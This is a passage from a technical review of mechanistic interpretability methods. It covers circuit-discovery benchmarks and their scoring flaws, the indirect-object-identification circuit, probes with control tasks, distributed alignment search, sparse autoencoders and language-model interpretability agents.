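$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i+c_k)}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

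where $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the sum equal $k$. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The rest of each signal comes from the counterfactual prompt. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour at every budget.

MAttr's average CPR on the leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits show the measured preference several times more strongly than the model does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found on MIB's public test data that most of MAttr's lead came from this overshoot. Their own method, JuntaLearner, competes with MAttr, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues identify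 the same flaw in CPR and also point out that it gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model.

Both groups therefore propose scores that give small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much removing a circuit harms performance on its own task, and subtract the average harm to performance on other tasks. This penalises circuits that contain general-purpose components.

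On MIB, an untuned run of JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on CMD and both removal measures. MAttr did better on faithfulness when small circuits had more weight. The removal tests covered only attention heads and used as few as 17 pairs of prompts, and JuntaLearner ran only once per combination of model and task. JuntaLearner's advantage is therefore less certain than MAttr's improvement over older methods, which was statistically significant on the public test data.

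MIB+, a newer benchmark by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, extends MIB with individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features as units, and with eight more tasks on Llama. Another newer benchmark, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, uses InterpBench to grade explanations of what a circuit's components do, since the correct explanation is known from the program behind each network.

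### Finding causal variables

In MIB's second track, researchers supply a causal model and test whether a method can locate one of its variables in the activations. The causal model for addition, for example, has a variable for carrying the one. The score is the percentage of cases in which patching the located variable changes the answer as the causal model predicts. This track also uses RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

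These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The two masking methods select dimensions of the activation or autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation that isolates the variable. The last two methods, by Hirlimann and colleagues, add nonlinear functions to DAS.

| Variable | Mask over dimensions | Mask over autoencoder features | DAS | DAS with a simple nonlinearity | DAS with an MLP |
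|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 | Not submitted |
| Position of the right answer | 66 | 58 | 77 | Not submitted | 81 |

Autoencoder features did worse than the ordinary dimensions on every variable in the table. The best methods used the proposed causal model during training. The track therefore measures how well researchers can locate a variable they already have in mind, but not how well an automated search would discover it.

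The nonlinear methods scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on questions about cities but did no better on the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't use.

### Whether success transfers to ordinary networks

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. In the example that counts "a"s, a method could find the circuit just by listing the components with nonzero weights. InterpBench removes this shortcut by training its networks, which gives the other components nonzero weights too. But unlike ordinary training, its training forces each variable into an assigned place and penalises backup pathways that compensate for a patched component.

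The competition results suggest that the method that does best on a network with a known algorithm may not do best on pretrained models. On an InterpBench network, where higher scores are better and a random ranking got 0.44, EAP with average replacement values scored 0.78 and EAP-IG scored 0.71. On the pretrained models, EAP-IG had the better CMD in ten of eleven columns. This is weak evidence because it includes only one known-answer network and CMD doesn't measure how many correct edges a method finds. The CMD test also used counterfactual values, as EAP-IG's search did, which may have favored it.

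Huang and colleagues extracted short programs from small trained transformers, which shows that some ordinary networks resemble compiled ones. A failure on a known-answer network is still more informative than a success, because a method that can't handle a tidy network is unlikely to work on an untidy one. But a method can also score lower for finding a correct description that differs from the planted one.

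### Several correct explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour to explain and accept the usual criteria, such as reproducing the behaviour or matching the network under interventions.
2. If these criteria determine the explanation, only one candidate should meet them.
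3. For a small enough MLP trained on a Boolean function, it is possible to list and test every candidate.
4. In every case they tested, more than one candidate met the criteria.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" concludes that the criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network, and one algorithm matched several subspaces.

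A network with two hidden neurons shows how several algorithms can match. For input bits $a$ and $b$, let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

and read any output above 0.5 as a 1. The network answers 1 when exactly one bit is 1. One description is that $h_1$ detects whether at least one bit is 1, $h_2$ detects whether both are, and the output requires the first without the second. Another description is that the two neurons together store the number of ones, and the output checks whether that number is one.

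Both descriptions pass their intervention tests. Suppose both bits are 1, so $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and a researcher replaces $h_2$ with 0, its value in a run where both bits are 0. The output becomes 2, which counts as a 1. The first description predicts this, since the neurons now indicate at least one 1 but not two. The second description treats the pair of neurons as one variable, so it only predicts what happens when both change together, and those predictions are also correct.

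The other forms of ambiguity are just as easy to produce. A gate that gives a high output only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true. If a value passes unchanged through two layers, patching it in either layer has the same effect. The complete enumeration covers only very small networks. Larger networks have more behaviour that could rule out candidates, but also many more candidates.

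### What happens when any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, point out that the definition of causal abstraction allows any map from activations to an algorithm's variables, although most researchers use linear ones. They prove, under assumptions they call reasonable, that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted, so finding a match would provide no information about the network.

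A small example shows how the map can do all the work. Suppose a network has simply memorised which numbers from 0 to 11 are divisible by 6, and its hidden activation is different for each number $n$. A complicated enough map can translate that activation into three values:

$$\left(n \bmod 2,\quad n \bmod 3,\quad \lfloor n/6 \rfloor\right).$$

These values identify $n$, so the map also works in reverse. The number 9 becomes (1, 0, 1). Replacing the first value with the one from 4, which is 0, gives (0, 0, 1), the values for 6. The reverse map then inserts the network's activation for 6, and the network classifies the number as divisible. An algorithm that checks divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately gives the same answer. The two also agree on every other swap, even though the network never checks divisibility by 2 or by 3.

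### Restricting maps, preferring short descriptions, or accepting several

One reply is to restrict the maps, for instance to rotations. The anchor assumption of Saulus and colleagues is stricter and makes the factors themselves unique. But any restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, and if it is wrong, the method may miss the real variables. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs such an assumption to be informative. Even a linear map can memorise its training examples if the layer has more dimensions than there are examples, so researchers also need to test the map on new inputs. As a further control, they can fit the same map to a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with autoencoders.

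A second reply is to prefer the shortest combined description of the algorithm and the map. A table of the remainders after division by 2 and 3 for a million numbers would take about 2.6 million bits, while two directions in a layer of 96 neurons take about 6,000 at 32 bits per weight. This penalises maps that work as lookup tables, but a map could also read the number from the activation and calculate the remainders with a short formula. The length also depends on which operations the description language provides, and a network can run a long procedure even when a short one would give the same answers.

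The third reply is to accept several explanations and choose among them by what they predict. In the two-neuron network, the description with separate detectors is more useful to someone who wants to change one neuron, because the counting description doesn't predict the effect of that change. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring explanations to meet several complementary criteria, which would rule out more candidates but might still leave more than one. Benchmarks could allow for this by giving full marks to any explanation that passes the same intervention tests as the planted one.

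### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even with an agreed test for a correct circuit, finding the smallest one can take an impractical amount of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets. About 770 trillion of those sets contain exactly ten heads.

Searching more cleverly doesn't always solve the problem. Imagine a network whose output is 1 only if all six of its neurons are active, where five earlier components activate these neurons:

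| Component | Neurons it activates |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 |
| R | 1, 4 |
| S | 2, 5 |
| T | 3, 6 |

The smallest circuit that keeps the output at 1 is P and Q. A search that removes one component at a time, starting with P and then Q, is left with R, S and T. It can't remove any of these, so it stops with three components instead of two.

Choosing the fewest components that activate every neuron is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A method that always found the smallest circuit would have to solve this problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and circuits in real networks may be easier to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the general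 problem, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites it in its work on circuit searches with provable guarantees.

Scoring components separately takes little compute but can rank them wrongly. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, a main group of heads supplies the right name and other heads act as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main group had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, because the backups took over. When they held varying sets of later components at their normal values, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

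JuntaLearner accounts for such interactions by sampling. It draws sets of components, patches each set as a whole, and makes the components of high-scoring sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads down to one in GPT-2 small. The number of passes depends on how many steps, sets and prompts the researchers choose, not on the number of components. The method tests only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the circuit it returns may not be the smallest.

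## Comparison with manual circuit analysis and hypothesis-driven probing

Researchers often judge a circuit search by how much of one manual study's findings it recovers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed a book to". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

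### Tracing a circuit by hand

They worked backwards from the output, repeating two steps. First, they used path patching to find heads that directly affect the part of the model they had already explained. Path patching replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, and they took the replacement from the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names. Second, they examined where these heads attend and designed experiments to test what each one seemed to do.

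In the first round, the researchers started at the logits and found three heads that raise the score of the right name. These heads attended strongly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they passed names directly through the weights that determine what each head copies. The same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the next round, the researchers looked for whatever makes these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They found four more heads, and repeated the process back towards the input.

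The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, which fall into seven classes:

| Class | Where the heads attend in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From "went" to the first "John" | Mark "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
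| S-inhibition | From "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies from head to head | Replace the name movers if someone ablates them |

Together, the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

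### How the manual circuit did on its own tests

With everything else ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. To see whether anything was missing, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and calculated

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. The result should be small for every choice of $K$. If the circuit had no backup heads, for example, removing the name movers would ruin the circuit but hardly affect the model.

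The difference stayed small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class. But when the researchers chose $K$ one head at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore omits something important. The sets that produced large differences usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

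"Interpretability in the Wild" compares its full circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with a smaller one that leaves out the backup and negative name mover heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's fell short by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would look better, even though it is less complete.

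The best evidence for their explanation is a prediction that proved correct. If the model rules out "John" because it is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

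The study has five authors, who skipped some checks for lack of time. They also didn't explain what the MLPs do, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### What automated searches recovered

ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, took eight minutes on one GPU to search for this circuit. Conmy and colleagues gave it 50 sentences from a single template. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manually identified circuit. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers, and the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether they included previous token heads. A lower threshold gave a circuit with 443 edges, which included negative name movers but also several heads not mentioned in the manual study.

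On the year-span task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which belong to the manual circuit. Conmy and colleagues represented that circuit as 262 edges, so ACDC's precision is 100% and its recall is 26%. The 68 edges cover all five types of component in the manual circuit.

The recall figure depends on how Conmy and colleagues converted the manual circuit into edges. The original study described groups of components and connected every earlier layer to some of the attention heads. Listing all those connections would have more than doubled the circuit's size, so Conmy and colleagues included only those from early MLPs.

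Recovery also depends on the output measure. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separates edges in the manual circuit from the rest, on a scale where random guessing gives about 0.5. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on indirect object identification and 0.85 on year spans. With each task's own measure, it scored 0.59 and 0.46, respectively.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

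Suppose people list ten edges, of which eight matter, and overlook four others that also matter. Measured against their list, a search that returned exactly the twelve important edges would have 67% precision and 80% recall. A search that reproduced the list, including its mistakes, would score 100% on both.

A manual circuit for completing Python documentation had eight heads, two of which turned out to be irrelevant to the task. ACDC left those two out and found another head that had been added to the manual circuit later to improve performance. But the manual study also found that one head does different jobs at different positions in the text, which ACDC couldn't find because its graph combined all positions into one node.

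A manual study and an automated search can miss the same components. For indirect object identification, Conmy and colleagues took their replacement activations from the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues had designed. Neither method will detect a component that behaves identically on the original and three-name sentences, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

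Researchers have manually analysed only a few behaviours. Khadka could check MechRL's circuits against published components for six new behaviours, but not for naming a country's capital, which had no published circuit of this kind. Automated searches are most useful for behaviours that nobody has analysed, where this comparison isn't possible.

### Probes and control tasks

Probing starts with a property that someone has already named. Researchers collect activations $h$, label each one, and train a classifier such as

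$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

to predict the labels. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build up a large catalogue of the information present in activations. They tested for properties such as grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence, and sentence length.

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works, such as having learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving each distinct word a fixed random label and training the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

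For example, a linear probe might predict parts of speech with 95% accuracy and random labels with 70%, for a selectivity of 25 points. A larger probe might score 96% and 93%. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so its success on parts of speech is weaker evidence about the network.

A layer may also contain information that the network doesn't use. A control task can't detect this. In the earlier example of a layer with coordinates $x$ and $y$, where the output equals $y$, a probe could read $x$ perfectly even though $x$ has no effect. Researchers need to ablate or patch the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes.

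### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A probe can also fail because its labels don't match the way the network represents the property. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on text lists of moves from Othello games, with no picture of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes worked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and empty, relative to the player about to move, and linear probes worked well.

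The reason is easy to see with two numbers. Let $s$ be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece is then the product $st$:

| Player to move | Piece | $s$ | $t$ | $st$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
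| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

If all four cases are equally common, $st$ is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of $s$ and $t$. A linear probe for colour would therefore do no better than chance on occupied squares, even if the activations stored $s$ and $t$ perfectly. A nonlinear probe can succeed by multiplying the two numbers, which makes the representation look more complicated than it is.

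Storing "mine" and "yours" helps the model because the rules for a legal move are then the same for both players. An unsupervised search could find this direction without anyone choosing the right labels first. But someone would still have to work out what the direction means, and expecting colours might hinder that interpretation as much as it hindered the probing.

### Distributed alignment search

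Unlike a probe, distributed alignment search tests whether the network uses a variable as a researcher proposes. The researcher writes a small causal model and chooses one of its variables. The method then searches for a subspace of the activations that plays the same role as that variable.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used it to study how GPT-2 small adds three numbers after fine-tuning. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. To test this, the method runs the network on a base input and a source input, whose activations are $h_b$ and $h_s$. It then replaces $h_b$ with

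$$h_b + R^\top(Rh_s - Rh_b),$$

where the rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This gives the activation its source value along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's answer matches the causal model's as often as possible.

Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 1. Different hypotheses predict different answers after the swap:

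| Variable that the subspace should store | Value from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number + second number | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Second number + third number | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| First number + third number | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

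Pîslar and colleagues found that the network stores the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the complete sum fits. Between these layers, the sum of the first two numbers fits best of the three partial sums, but none of them fits perfectly. The complete sum fits at every layer, but this is not very informative, because copying everything that determines the answer will always change the answer.

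The researchers conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. On similar tasks, a single circuit search can merge several mechanisms. The researchers therefore combine several causal models and assign each input to one of them, or to none if no model fits. The explanation becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs.

The method tests only the hypotheses that someone writes down. Pîslar and colleagues could list the simple ways to add three numbers, but few tasks have such a short list. A good score also isn't conclusive, since the subspace might work through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

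### Missing the Pizza algorithm

Probing can appear to confirm a reasonable but wrong hypothesis about how a network does modular addition. A researcher who knew about the Clock algorithm might probe a new network for sines and cosines of the input numbers. The probe would also succeed on a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, and the researcher might attribute the Clock formula's 75% score on that network to an imperfect fit.

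To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to compare sums with the same answer but different gaps between the inputs, such as 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 on a clock face. Someone who had never thought of an alternative to the Clock would have no reason to run this test.

Past experience might not help an analyst predict which algorithm a network has learned. Sager and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with many different learning rules. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same Fourier algorithm, and none produced the alternative that Zhong and colleagues had reported. Someone who had studied only these networks could reasonably expect to find the same algorithm in the next one.

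An automated circuit search can give researchers a set of components or directions before they have committed to a formula for what the network computes. It wouldn't determine which formula is correct, and researchers would still need to think of more than one that fits.

### Sparse autoencoders against supervised probes

Researchers who know which concept they want to find can use labelled examples directly instead of learning a large dictionary and hoping that one of its features matches. Comparisons from 2025 mostly favour the direct approach.

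Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which autoencoder features ought to help, such as very few labels, incorrect labels, or test data that differs from the training data. Autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset, adding autoencoders to the options didn't consistently improve the results.

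*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect 500 concepts in text from the activations of two Gemma-2 models. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1, supervised linear probes scored about 0.94. Autoencoder features scored about 0.70, even though the concepts came from those features' own automatic labels. Using labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept raised the autoencoder score to about 0.92, so most of the gap came from choosing features by their automatic labels.

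The MIB intervention tests on Llama-3.1 8B show a similar gap. Distributed alignment search scored 8 to 19 points higher than a mask over autoencoder features.

These results show that a learned dictionary is a poor substitute for labelled examples when those are available. Every test supplied the concept, so the results don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for discovery. Autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows what to label. For example, Marks and colleagues had a person look through a classifier's features for any that were irrelevant to predicting professions.

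### Language-model agents that follow the manual workflow

Language models can now carry out the part of manual analysis that comes after a circuit search. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. The agent receives 20 example prompts and the list of components in a circuit. For each component, it repeats the following steps:

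1. Read the results of the previous experiments.
2. Write three to five hypotheses about what the component does.
3. Choose new experiments, including new prompts, to test them.

The experiments available to the agent include activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into predictions of the next token. Once the agent has a final description of every component, a language model groups the components by function. The system still uses hypotheses but writes them automatically, and a person has to supply the task and the circuit.

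Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, ranging from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. The agent used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published one. The agent's results were often close to the published ones but rarely matched them perfectly.

The agent did no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass. The agent's extra experiments may have added little, but the score measures only the final description, not whether a system tested its hypotheses on new prompts, which the agent did and the simpler system couldn't do.

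### Wrong answer keys and remembered answers

Some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the published descriptions. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't consistently find this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

A more serious problem is that the language model may be able to give the answer without analysing the network. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for indirect object identification, it listed specific heads and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly used different terms from the original paper. For another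 task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one even though it showed no sign of having memorised the result.

To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies. Performance hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The systems therefore needed the evidence to do well, but it is unclear why scores stayed stable at lower noise levels. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

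They also developed a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They swapped the weights that decide where a head attends, then separately swapped those that decide what it copies, and averaged the two effects to get a distance between heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

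$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
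| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems clearly beat random groups, but their average scores were usually lower than those of the published groups. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. Researchers could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent result. However, the score covers only attention heads and doesn't measure whether the descriptions of the groups are right.

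Networks with planted algorithms avoid both problems, since the correct explanation is known and a language model can't have read about a newly trained network. Lucky guesses are still possible, especially if the planted algorithms are familiar.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the researcher already knows and what kind of answer would be useful.

| Purpose | Suitable method | Inputs needed | Cost | Typical error | Suitable test |
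|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a known concept | Linear probe, or distributed alignment search for a variable in a proposed causal model | Labelled activations, or input pairs and the causal model | Low for a probe; more for alignment search, which runs the network during training | Labels that don't match the network's variables, or information that the network doesn't use | A control task, then an intervention on the direction |
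| Find an unknown mechanism | Gradient-based circuit search, followed by ACDC if the graph is small enough | Task prompts, usually with contrasting versions, and an output measure | A few passes for gradient scores, thousands for ACDC, then people's time to interpret the result | Missing backup or negative components, or several mechanisms merged into one circuit | Removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model |
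| Recover a full algorithm | Program extraction for small networks, with manual analysis of any steps it can't name | Inputs of varied length, the network's answers and a library of operations | Training and pruning for each network, plus manual work | A program that gives the same answers by a different method | Cases where rival algorithms predict different internal values or scores |
| Study a large model | Attribution graphs built from transcoders | Trained transcoders, a prompt and an output to explain | Up to thousands of GPU-hours for the transcoders, then seconds or minutes per graph and much longer to interpret it | Important steps hidden in error terms or frozen attention, and wrong feature labels | Predicted interventions on the original model, with labels fixed beforehand |
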